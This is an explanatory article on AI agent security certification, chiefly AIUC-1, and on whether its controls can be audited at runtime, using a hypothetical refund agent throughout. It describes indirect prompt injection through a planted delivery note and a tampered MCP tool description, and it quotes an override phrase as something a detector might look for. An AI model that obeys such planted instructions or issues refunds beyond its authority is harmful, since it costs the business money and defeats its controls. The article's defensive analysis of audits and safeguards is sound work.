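# Certification standards for AI agent security, and whether they can be audited at runtime

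## AI agents, security controls and what an audit can show

Certification of AI agents is a form of third-party assurance in which an outside body examines an AI system that acts through software tools and states that it meets a published list of security requirements. Its vocabulary and much of its method come from audits of software companies, which several bodies have adapted to agents since 2025. The best known scheme is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). People who build, buy and audit agents disagree about how much a buyer can infer from a certificate that is a few months old, and about whether anyone can check the claims behind it while the agent is running.

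### A refund agent and its parts

An online shop might run an agent on its customer-service chat, with access to the order database and the power to issue refunds. When a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, a language model receives the message together with the shop's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a function, in this case one that looks up the customer's last order. The model can't query the database itself, so ordinary software reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs another tool call, for a $40 refund, and the payment service sends the money. Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a common protocol called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It lets the shop add a ready-made tool, such as one for changing delivery addresses,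 without writing its own connector.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. NIST uses "AI agent" and "AI agent system" interchangeably. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board on AI in finance, argues for distinguishing them. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and, with some autonomy, selects and carries out actions. The agentic system is everything the agent works within, including prompts, memory, tools, permissions, other agents and the people who oversee it. Auditors need this distinction because risk depends on the system as well as the model. If a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds,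 the risk is much greater with no refund limit than with a $100 limit, so an assessment of the model alone cannot settle whether the retailer has its deployment under control.

Suppose someone places an order and writes in the delivery-note field that support staff have approved a full refund on all of this customer's purchases. Weeks later, the agent looks up the order and the note enters the model's input. If the model then outputs a series of refund calls, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. This one is indirect because the attacker never addressed the agent. Typing the same words in the chat window would be a direct injection.

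In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and programmers can enforce the separation, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no such separation. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools and, in the shop's case, could issue refunds.

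Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST's notice includes the behaviour of uncompromised models among security risks. An agent that misreads an order and refunds $400 for a $40 kettle fits this category.

### Controls, and who vouches for them

A security control is a measure that makes a harm less likely, detects it or limits the damage. AIUC's submission outlines several for the refund agent: a list of approved tools, limits on the size or rate of transactions, a record of every tool call and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions. Controls can also be purely organisational, such as a quarterly review of which employees may change the refund limit.

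How well a control works depends a good deal on where it sits. The shop could write "never refund more than $100" into the system prompt, but the model might follow the attacker's instruction instead. The shop could also have the payment service reject any refund above $100, whatever the model outputs. A check like this, made outside the model before the action is carried out, is called a policy gate.

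Someone then has to vouch for the controls. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that something fulfils specified requirements. The statement is a declaration if the shop issues it about its own agent, and certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the shop and has no interest as a user of the agent. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that the certifier itself is competent, impartial and consistent. A consultant who audits the agent on the shop's behalf and under its control counts as the shop for these purposes. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity does not, of itself, give any legal guarantee.

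Certificates have traditionally covered organisations more than individual products. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that people most often associate certification with management system standards, such as ISO 9001. A well-run company can still deploy a badly configured agent, which is one reason to want certificates that name the agent.

SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, make the distinction that matters most for agents, between whether controls are suitably designed and whether they operate effectively. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform that METR, a non-profit research group, uses to test AI models. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, and would meet the company's commitments "if its controls operated effectively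 as of that date". The firm gave no opinion on whether they did operate effectively, and it did not examine the controls at Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform. It signed the report on December 16, four and a half months after the date its opinion covers, and warned against projecting its conclusions into the future, since conditions change and compliance can slip.

According to Deloitte, a Type 2 report contains everything in a Type 1 report and adds tests of whether the controls operated effectively over six to twelve months, with a description of the tests and their results. ANS (2025), a managed-services company, obtained a Type 2 report covering August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025. For the refund agent, a Type 1 auditor would confirm that the payment service has a $100 limit and that the limit would stop a $400 refund. A Type 2 auditor would check refunds from across the year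 for any above $100, and find out who changed the limit during that period and who approved the changes.

Even so, a Type 2 report covers only a fixed period in the past and only the controls that the company chose to state. If the shop never listed a control against injected instructions, it could receive a clean report while its agent follows every instruction it reads in a delivery note.

### Design, testing and runtime

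An auditor can look for evidence about the $100 limit at three moments in the life of the agent.

At the design stage, the evidence is documents and configuration. The auditor reads the refund policy, finds the refund limit in the payment service's settings, and checks that the agent's credentials give it no other way to move money. This can show that the limit exists and makes sense, but not that the code enforces it.

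Testing means running trials before a release or between releases. If a shop's AI agent may refund up to $100 at a time, testers might ask it for $101, plant instructions in delivery notes, claim to be the shop's manager, or request ten refunds of $99 each. The ten requests can expose a problem that a document review can miss, because a limit on single refunds can work perfectly and still allow $990 in total. But a test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, against the configuration they tested.

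Runtime evidence comes from live operation, such as which refunds the agent requested and what the gate did with each. The auditor therefore does not have to worry that the test version differs from the real one. However, a quarter with no recorded breaches may mean that the controls held, or only that nobody attacked. Live records cover only the inputs that happened to arrive, so a tester who deliberately tries rare attacks for an afternoon may learn more about them than a year of ordinary traffic would show.

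ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about events that have already occurred, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Records from a running agent are good evidence for verification. A buyer deciding whether to install the agent wants validation, which requires inference from past records, tests and the agent's design together.

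"Auditable at runtime" is a looser phrase than it looks, and people use it for at least three different things.

Auditing at runtime can mean live monitoring, in which software or staff watch tool calls as they happen and can halt the agent. David C recommends logging tool use partly for this purpose, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, and a burst of failed calls may reveal them early. Monitoring can limit the damage from an attack in progress, but on its own it gives an outside auditor very little, since there is nothing to examine a month later if nobody recorded what the dashboard showed.

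It can also mean reviewing records afterwards. The auditor checks the logs for a period against the rules, much as in a Type 2 examination, though software can now check every action where an accountant would have drawn a sample. AIUC proposes that these execution records include inputs and outputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used, the outcomes at policy gates and any human approvals. It would treat the model's written-out reasoning as an unverified supplement, because that text may not reflect how the model arrived at an action. The value of such a review depends on the logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) distinguishes who could have altered a record from what the record covers. A log that nobody could have altered is still poor evidence about refunds if it omits one of the two payment routes.

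The most demanding sense is proof that a rule held on every action. For the refund limit, this takes a rule that a machine can evaluate, a gate that no refund can bypass, a record of each decision in which a missing entry would show, and some reason to believe that record. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it survives. From weakest to strongest, the grades are an agent's own account of what it did, logs that the provider controls, records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds so that later tampering can be detected, and records produced inside attested execution, where the hardware attests to which code ran. All of this is conceivable for "no refund above $100". It is much harder to see how it would work for "refund only customers who deserve it", and proof that the agent kept to the limit would not show whether the customers deserved their refunds.

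ISO/IEC defines surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a certificate valid, so it is different from all of these. A certifier that repeats the audit every year is doing surveillance, even if it never looks at a live tool call.

### Which assumptions agents strain

According to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents to NIST's request for comments on agent security widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Much of that adaptation concerns four assumptions that make ordinary software easier to certify.

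One assumption is that the product on the market is the one the auditor examined. This was never strictly true of online software, which changes all the time, and auditors coped by examining how a company manages its changes. But some changes to an agent happen outside the company. The model's provider may issue an update, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy scores do not capture. Newer models are not always more reliable. AIUC's list of material changes, those large enough to put an earlier conclusion in doubt, includes changes to the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and threat environment. The shop's agent could therefore need reassessment because the threats have changed, even if nobody has altered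 the agent.

Agents' behaviour is also often not repeatable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the models under agents are often non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires the same input to give the same output. The Princeton researchers evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that agents frequently produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Their models date from early 2024 to late 2025, so the results may not apply to this year's. To illustrate the danger, they describe an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. If each attempt is independent, a customer who asks up to three times has about a 94% chance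 of getting the refund.

By the same arithmetic, testers need many trials to rule out occasional failures. An agent that wrongly pays out on one attempt in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five trials in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs roughly 300 trials without a failure for each wording of each scenario.

An auditor cannot assume that an agent will receive only a bounded set of inputs. Ordinary programs also accept arbitrary text, but their designers can often make its content irrelevant. To prevent SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands in a form field, a programmer uses parameterised queries, so the database never treats the field's contents as a command. An auditor can check that the queries are parameterised without trying every input. No equivalent exists for language models. David C points out that there are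 infinite ways to rephrase an attack, so blocking a thousand phrasings is evidence only about those phrasings and perhaps close variants. The Princeton group found that harmless rewording can also change what an agent does.

A conventional refund program has a fixed set of capabilities, which an auditor can list from the code. An agent's capabilities depend on its tools and how it combines them. For example, reading orders and sending email are each fairly harmless, but an agent that can do both can email the customer list to a stranger. Each new tool added over MCP can be combined with all the existing ones. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) concludes that static risk assessments are insufficient for agents. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm with a commercial interest in the alternative to static assessments, but the point about tools doesn't depend on his conclusion.

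These difficulties apply mostly to the model and much less to the software around it. The $100 check in the payment service has a version number, takes a single number as input, gives the same answer every time and does only one thing, so conventional certification suits it very well. David C's advice to rely on deterministic safeguards therefore also helps auditors, though he does not discuss this. Each rule that the shop moves out of the prompt and into a gate becomes a rule that an auditor can check by familiar means. The model must still judge whether this particular kettle arrived cracked.

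## What AIUC-1 requires of an AI agent

AIUC-1 covers both the software around an agent and the behaviour of the model inside it. Requirement D003, for example, calls for limits on what an agent can do with its tools, and an auditor can find these limits in the settings of a payment service. Requirement C003 calls for safeguards against harmful outputs, including biased or deceptive ones, but an auditor has much less evidence for checking these safeguards.

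### Six groups and 51 requirements

Each requirement states an aim in a sentence or two, followed by controls, which are the specific measures an auditor looks for. AIUC revises the list of requirements about once a quarter. The July 15, 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 53 entries, of which 51 are active. The other two were retired when AIUC merged E007, on recording approvals of system changes, into E004, and E014, on transparency reports, into E017. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which summarizes the January 2026 version, has 49 requirements.

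| Group | January 2026 | July 2026 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 7 | 8 | Use of customer data, the agent's access to data, leaks of personal data and secrets |
| B. Security | 9 | 10 | Adversarial testing, detection of attacks, limits on actions, interfaces, generated code |
| C. Safety | 12 | 12 | Harmful and out-of-scope outputs, testing before release, human review |
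| D. Reliability | 4 | 4 | False statements by the model, tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | 15 | Failure plans, approval of changes, suppliers, logs, disclosure to users |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | Misuse for cyber attacks and for weapons of mass destruction |
| Total | 49 | 51 | |

Other published totals differ, partly because people count different things. LatticeFlow AI counts 49 controls, but AIUC calls these items requirements. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* mentions "50+ controls", which also looks like a count of requirements. The July text gives no total for what AIUC itself calls controls, and counting its bullet points would not produce one, because a single control can cover several bullets (D004.1 covers three).

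The group names are a poor guide to which controls matter for security. Limits on tool calls come under reliability, next to the requirements on false statements, while data access comes under privacy and logging under accountability. A buyer who read only group B would miss the controls most relevant to a refund agent. Group F has the most alarming name but requires little of most companies. Its core measure is to have results from the model's developer showing how it tested for dangerous capabilities and what it did about them.

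Few agents will face all 51 requirements. AIUC sets the scope of each audit by the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context. Its online registry, which holds the authoritative version of the standard, links requirements to capabilities. The myctrl.tools page *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the entry for D004 from April 2026, lists the capability as "Automation". For E010, on acceptable-use policy, myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* lists it as "Universal". An online shop's refund agent writes no code, so B010, on generated code, would presumably not apply.

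*What to Make of AIUC-1* points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data flows. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but the July text of the standard contains none. A shop with two agents could certify the one that tracks parcels and leave out the one that issues refunds. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't help someone worried about refunds.

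### Mandatory and optional measures

A whole requirement can be optional. AIUC's submission describes C007 (flagging high-risk outputs for human review), C009 (letting users intervene in real time) and E013 (a quality management system) as optional. It also treats C008 (monitoring across risk categories) and E017 (system documentation) as requirements that a company may select. There may be others. The July text leaves these designations to the registry, where AIUC can change them.

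AIUC sorts the measures within each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". This wording can mislead people who know ISO standards, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. AIUC's shoulds are closer to ISO's shalls. The registry entry for D004 marks the shoulds as "Core", while AIUC calls a may such as human approval "supplemental", meaning the company can choose whether to include it. A company that leaves out an optional requirement can presumably ignore the shoulds within it too.

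Even AIUC-1's "should" items leave companies a lot of room, because most consist of a short general instruction followed by examples. Under D003, the instruction is to implement "tool call validation and authorization", and the examples are restricting calls to approved functions and MCP servers and checking their parameters before execution. A company can still comply by validating tool calls another way, if its auditor judges that way good enough. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards.

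The measures most specific to agents are often optional in AIUC-1. They include checking each tool call against a policy before it runs, watching for altered tool definitions, giving each agent its own identity, and keeping logs that nobody can edit without detection. A certificate doesn't show that a company has any of these measures unless the accompanying report names them.

### A refund traced through five controls

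AIUC's submission discusses a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. It cites four controls under D003, which covers restricting unsafe tool calls, and one under D004, which covers testing tool calls. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs the technical tests.

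Suppose a customer of the online shop has six past orders worth $80 each and plants a delivery note claiming approval for refunds on all of them. The agent obeys and outputs six refund calls, totaling $480. The shop has its usual $100 limit on single refunds.

D003.1 covers how tools are authorised and validated, and the evidence for it is configuration. The shop would show its auditor the list of functions the agent may call, and perhaps the code that checks that an order belongs to the customer and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. These checks would stop a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, or a call to a payment tool that the shop never approved. They would not stop the six calls in the delivery note example, because all six use an approved tool, refer to real orders and ask for the right amounts.

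D003.2 covers limits, and the evidence for it is the limits themselves. AIUC's illustration mentions "rate or transaction limits", whereas the standard calls for "rate limits and transaction caps". Having both matters in this case because the $100 cap alone lets through all six $80 refunds, a total of $480, while a limit of two refunds per customer per day would stop the agent at $160. AIUC prescribes no figures, so if a shop capped refunds at $10,000, its auditor would have to decide whether that cap was meaningful.

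D003.3 suggests recording every tool call and monitoring for attempts at unauthorised access. The six refunds to one customer in a minute would all be in the log, but a monitor for unauthorised actions might not flag them, because each was within the agent's authority. Somebody would have to notice that so many refunds so quickly is odd. D003 does include reviewing patterns of tool use for anomalies, but this is optional.

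D003.4 covers human approval for sensitive operations. It produces evidence of an approval workflow and, once the agent is in use, a record of who approved what. An employee who saw six refund requests based on a delivery note would probably refuse them, so this control may be the shop's best protection against the attack. But AIUC labels it supplemental, unlike the other four controls, so a certified agent can issue refunds without any human involvement.

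D004.1 requires outside testing at least every three months. Qualified third parties try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions beyond its intended scope. The evidence is their report, which according to myctrl.tools must include the risk taxonomy (the list of risks tested), the method, the findings and a record of fixes with deadlines. Testers could plant the delivery note themselves and count the refunds. If all six went through, the shop could add the daily limit and have them try again. The April copy of the registry marks D004 as mandatory.

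The illustration ends with a record of the decision to deploy, containing the acceptance criteria, the findings and retests, the remaining risk, any conditions on approval and a threshold for monitoring. AIUC leaves this decision to the institution that uses the agent. The acceptance criteria matter to a buyer because the July text of the standard sets no maximum rate of successful attacks and no minimum number of trials. An agent that obeys one planted note in a hundred and an agent that obeys one in five might both have a report that meets the description of D004.1, and a buyer could distinguish them only by the criteria and results in the report.

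### Limits on what the agent can reach

Several requirements outside group D limit the damage that a successful injection can do.

A003 requires limits on data access based on the task, the user's role, the agent's role and the context. For example, an agent answering a customer's question about a kettle they ordered needs only that customer's order. If the order database enforces that limit, an injected instruction to list other customers' addresses fails regardless of what the model outputs.

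Setting such limits is the core measure. Most of the measures for managing many agents are optional, including a unique and cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent, permissions that cover a single subtask, and safeguards against an agent silently inheriting the wider permissions of the agent that called it. If the shop ran five agents on one shared account, its payment records would show that an agent had issued a refund but not which one. AIUC's advice on financial institutions is stricter, and the first outcome it lists for agents is that each has "a unique, attributable identity". AIUC-1 may make identity optional because it also has to suit much more modest deployments.

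B006 deals with actions beyond an agent's authority. Its core measures are technical restrictions, such as allowing connections only to approved services and MCP servers, and alerts when an agent exceeds its boundaries. A single optional ("may") measure covers several safeguards for the running agent, including a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for any code the agent executes, and scanning the agent's configuration files for planted instructions.

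Under AIUC-1, a company may also monitor MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after it has approved a tool, but it does not have to. An MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to work out when and how to use the tool. Suppose the shop approves a tool for changing delivery addresses. A month later, somebody breaks into the supplier's server and adds a line to the description telling agents to include the customer's full order history in every call. The description now contains a prompt injection that the shop's original review will not reveal, but that monitoring would catch.

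AIUC-1's optional measures also include hooks that check every tool call, whichever tool it goes to, against a written policy before the call goes ahead. D003 already makes some policy gates core measures by covering tool call authorisation and transaction caps, such as the shop's $100 limit. The optional hooks would add a general checkpoint, which matters for runtime audits because it could also record a decision for every action the agent attempts.

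A008 concerns credentials and other secrets, such as the key that lets the agent use the payment service. Core measures include detecting credentials that users paste into their messages, keeping secrets out of generated code and storing users' credentials securely. One of AIUC's examples is to fetch a credential only when the agent calls a tool and never keep it in the model's context window, the text the model works from. An attacker who takes control of the model's output can ask the model to repeat anything in that text, so keeping the key out of it prevents this kind of leak.

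The aim of A008 includes preventing secrets from leaking through logs, but the one control specifically about removing secrets from logs and conversation history is optional (a "may") rather than a core measure. For personal data, A006 makes safeguards against leaks through logs a core measure. A company could keep an otherwise careful log of tool calls with a working password in it, and an auditor would have to rely on the wording of A008's aim to object.

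B008 protects the connections between an agent and everything else. Callers, including MCP connections and other agents, must authenticate themselves, and data must be secure in transit. It is optional to sign messages cryptographically, so that the recipient can detect alterations, and to check the inputs and outputs of MCP tools against a fixed format. These are standard good practices, but they offer little protection against prompt injection. The shop's agent receives the delivery note from the shop's own database over an encrypted connection, so the malicious text comes from an authenticated source and has not been altered in transit.

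### Testing for attacks and detecting them

B001 calls for adversarial testing at least once a quarter. AIUC's examples include structured red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), prompt injection, jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its restrictions), and simulated malicious tool calls. B001 covers how well the system withstands hostile input in general, while D004 covers whether the agent's tool calls stay within bounds. The company also needs a taxonomy of attacks to test against. AIUC suggests NIST's 2023 classification, though its own submission cites the 2025 edition.

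The remaining core measures in B001 cover what the company does after testing. It must store test documentation securely, because attackers could reuse the successful attacks recorded there. It must also have a process for acting on findings, such as giving each problem an owner and a deadline. An agent that fails many tests can therefore still meet B001, as long as the company tests it every quarter and follows up on the results.

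B002 covers detection during operation, through alerts on suspicious inputs, a log of suspected attacks and the response to each, and a quarterly review of the detection rules. Screening inputs before they reach the model is optional in B002, but automated filtering at that point is the core measure of B005, a separate requirement. The two overlap a good deal and seem to differ mainly in purpose. B005 is about moderation tools that block or warn, while B002 is about noticing an attack and responding to it. Both depend on recognising hostile text, and a detector that looks for phrases like "ignore your instructions" could easily miss a polite note saying that support has approved a refund.

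### Code written by agents

B010 applies to agents that generate code and is one of the two requirements that AIUC added between January and July 2026. Its core measures cover three sources of weakness, including common web vulnerabilities and the handling of logins and permissions. One measure against web vulnerabilities is to use parameterised database queries by default. For logins and permissions, AIUC suggests using established libraries rather than anything the model devises itself.

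The third source is dependencies, the ready-made packages that a program imports. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. AIUC's examples include checking that a suggested package exists in its registry, but this only helps until an attacker registers the name. Another example is guidance against typosquatted packages, whose names differ from a popular package's by a letter or two.

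B010 requires a company to have safeguards that "promote secure patterns", but it does not require the resulting code to be secure. A certificate therefore does not show a buyer that the code is secure. Probably no one could certify more than this, given the range of programs a coding agent might be asked to write.

### Changes, third parties and logs

E004 requires a company to define which changes to its AI system need approval, and to name a person accountable for each. The list must include the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, adding or removing guardrails, and changes to the user's workflow. It also covers other changes with a material effect, and AIUC gives the example of a 10% shift in performance on evaluations.

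C002 requires internal testing before deployment for changes that need formal review or approval, so if a company leaves a type of change off its E004 list, C002 does not require the company to test it. AIUC's list does not name new tools or wider permissions, though a careful company would include them in its own. Both appear in the much longer list of material changes in AIUC's submission.

A large rise in errors can also fall short of the 10% figure. If a change reduced the share of test cases the refund agent handled correctly from 99% to 95%, performance would fall by only about 4%, but the share of wrong decisions would rise fivefold. E004 is of limited help when the model's provider updates a model without telling its customers, because nobody at the shop has a decision to approve. E006, on due diligence for model providers, lists data handling, security and compliance among its criteria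 but does not mention notice of model updates.

E009 requires logs of third-party connections, sessions and data exchanges, with details such as who connected, when and to what. Alerts on unusual patterns are optional. If the supplier of the shop's address tool began reading ten thousand orders a night, the required logs would show it, but it would be up to the shop whether anyone checked them before the next audit.

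E015 covers logging in general and matters most for runtime audits. Its core controls are a log of system activity (E015.1), including inputs, processing steps and outputs, and suitable storage for that log (E015.3), with retention periods and access controls. Two further controls are optional. E015.2 covers logging the full chain of execution, including the parameters and results of each tool call, work passed to other agents, and human approvals. E015.4 covers making logs tamper-evident and independently verifiable, so that changed or missing entries can be detected.

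A company can therefore pass with logs that it could edit itself, which on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale are only one grade better than the agent's own account. D003.3 helps somewhat, because it makes records of tool calls a core requirement. But most of the execution record that AIUC recommends in its submission falls under E015.2, which a company can decline.

The submission also goes further than the standard on stopping an agent. AIUC advises that a financial institution's staff should be able to pause or constrain an agent, and that the institution should test whether this works. AIUC-1's requirement about pausing an agent, C009, is optional and concerns intervention by users. The failure plans in E001 to E003 mention "system freeze capabilities" as one example of a remedy after a breach, a harmful output or a costly false statement. None of these requirements makes it a core measure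 to test whether an agent can be stopped.

### How the standard has changed

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025, and later revisions shifted its focus from the model to the whole system. In LatticeFlow AI's January 2026 list, E015 was titled "Log model activity" and B008 was titled "Protect model deployment environment". By July, both titles referred to the AI system instead. A003 changed from limiting "data collection" to limiting "data access", which should now depend on the agent's role as well as the user's. The standard now treats an agent as having its own permissions, rather than as simply acting for its user.

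The April 15, 2026 release dealt largely with agents' connections to other systems. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, an explainer for buyers, lists its themes as MCP, A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), identity and third-party monitoring. It reports that AIUC "updated or added" 14 requirements and 23 controls. Only two requirement numbers in the July text are missing from the January list, so at least 12 of the 14 must have been revisions of existing requirements.

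Those two numbers are A008, on secrets, and B010, on generated code. Both requirements reflect the spread of coding agents, which handle passwords and access keys and produce software that other people will run. The January list didn't directly address either activity. The July text also covers voice agents, though more briefly. E016 specifies an audio notice at the start of a call, telling the caller that there is no human on the line.

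The number of requirements has barely changed. If nothing else changed when AIUC merged E007 and E014 into other requirements in early 2026, the list went from 51 requirements to 49 and then back to 51. Two certificates could therefore each be based on 51 requirements even though only one involved examining how the agent handles passwords. AIUC recommends that assessment records name the version of the criteria used, and buyers of AIUC-1 certified agents have good reason to ask which version that was. If releases stay quarterly, the one after July's would be due in mid-October 2026.

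## Who tests, who audits and who issues the AIUC-1 certificate

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate deals with AIUC and an auditing firm. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The auditing firm gathers evidence, judges it against the requirements and writes a report. Much of the dispute over the certificate's value concerns how many of these jobs AIUC does.

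### From scoping to renewal

Suppose a software company sells the refund agent to online shops and wants to certify it. The process begins with scoping, which defines the agent, tools and data flows under review, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those that make the most decisions on their own, have access to the most sensitive data or could do the most damage.

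AIUC's own team then does a gap assessment with the company, gathering its policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures. For the refund agent, the team might find a $100 cap on single refunds but no limit on refunds per day. The same team helps the company close the gaps by rewriting policies or changing working practices or software.

Next, AIUC runs the technical tests, which cover false statements, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Schellman (2026), the audit firm that employs Sigman, refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. According to Sensiba, weaknesses are found and fixed at this stage, before certification. So if the refund agent obeys a planted delivery note, its maker can fix it and continue towards certification.

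The auditor's review of code, configuration and logs comes last. Sensiba combines the legal, operational, governance and technical evidence into one package, evaluates it against the requirements and sends its final report to AIUC. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing these materials, which suggests it could refuse a company the auditor had passed. It is less clear whether AIUC could certify a company over the auditor's objection. PowerToFly adds that the company receives the full audit report and a badge to show buyers.

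Sigman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, gives four to ten weeks, depending on how mature the company's AI governance is. Such a short process limits what an auditor can learn about new controls. If the refund agent's maker adds a daily limit in week three and receives its certificate in week eight, the auditor has at most five weeks of records showing that the limit works. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor would normally examine six to twelve months of records.

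The certificate is valid for 12 months, and Fin writes that it requires technical testing at least every three months to stay valid. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* calls this testing "continuous", but "quarterly" is more accurate. A full audit takes place once a year. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

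It is unclear what happens when an agent fails a retest. Fin and Schellman describe the recurring tests without giving a rule for failures. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board doesn't give one either, but it cites a separate AIUC page on re-certification that might. The July text of the standard requires companies to document results and track fixes, but it does not link a poor result to the loss of the certificate.

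This matters to anyone who buys between audits. If the refund agent earns its certificate in January and obeys ten of fifty planted notes in April, AIUC might suspend the certificate, set a deadline for repairs, or let it stand while the company works on the problem. A shop that buys the agent in May would want to know which. In its submission, AIUC recommends that financial institutions record whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If AIUC published the same information about its own certificates, the shop could look it up.

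### The auditors

Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in IT compliance, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor on February 3, 2026. It was also the first certification body that ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredited for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

Sensiba took longer to qualify. It received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then went through what it calls a "witness audit", in which AIUC observed it auditing a client, Cresta, which makes an AI platform for customer service. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on November 4, 2026, and described itself as one of only a few accredited firms.

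A witness audit can show whether an auditor understands the method and asks for the right evidence. But this was a small sample, Sensiba's first AIUC-1 assessment, and auditors are presumably more careful when the body that decides on their accreditation is watching.

Two larger certification companies, BSI and LRQA, are also involved. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises adversarial testing combined with a structured audit, in which BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls. The evidence for LRQA's involvement is weaker. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki entry, links it only to a pilot.

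AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate and accredits the firms that supply its audits. No outside body vouches for AIUC, so "accredited" means less here than readers of ISO certificates might expect. Zeltser contrasts this with ISO 42001, which has accredited certification bodies, and with SOC 2, which the American accounting profession governs. He concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

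He also worries about how companies choose their auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of a "fast and easy" process have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The refund agent's maker could likewise pick the AIUC-1 auditor it expects to ask the fewest questions. AIUC could presumably withdraw a careless firm's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be strict. But AIUC benefits when more companies get certified, so it isn't a neutral supervisor.

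### Who has a certificate, and what they have published

The wiki entry lists ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, and Intercom, which makes the Fin customer-service agent, as certified in 2026. UiPath, which sells office automation software, announced its certificate after an audit by Schellman, so presumably in or after February 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, followed on May 6, also with Schellman. On August 27, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed, and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Bramwell (2026) reported the most recent certificate, for the accounting software company BlackLine, on November 18.

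Nearly all of these companies claim to be the first of their kind to be certified. UiPath claims to be the first enterprise automation platform, Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory, KPMG the first Big Four accounting firm and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". AIUC-1 has evidently spread across several industries in less than a year, but one would also expect many firsts while few companies are certified.

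UiPath reports tests across more than 2,000 risk scenarios. KPMG reports more than 900 tests, covering false statements, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Fieldguide gives no figure for its own tests and says only that AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of scenarios. None of the three announcements gives a pass rate, the severity of any failures or the number of attempts per scenario. Without these, it is hard to tell from a count of tests how often an agent fails.

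The 2,000 scenarios also don't show that UiPath's agents had a tougher test than KPMG's. UiPath's certificate covers a suite of products, including a document-processing tool, an agent product and an assistant called Autopilot. If AIUC divided the scenarios equally among those three, each would have faced about 670, fewer than KPMG's single platform did.

The three releases do not include the full audit reports either. Fieldguide refers readers to its trust centre for more information, and a prospective customer can ask any of these companies for its report. That helps large buyers with security teams, but a small business may see only the badge.

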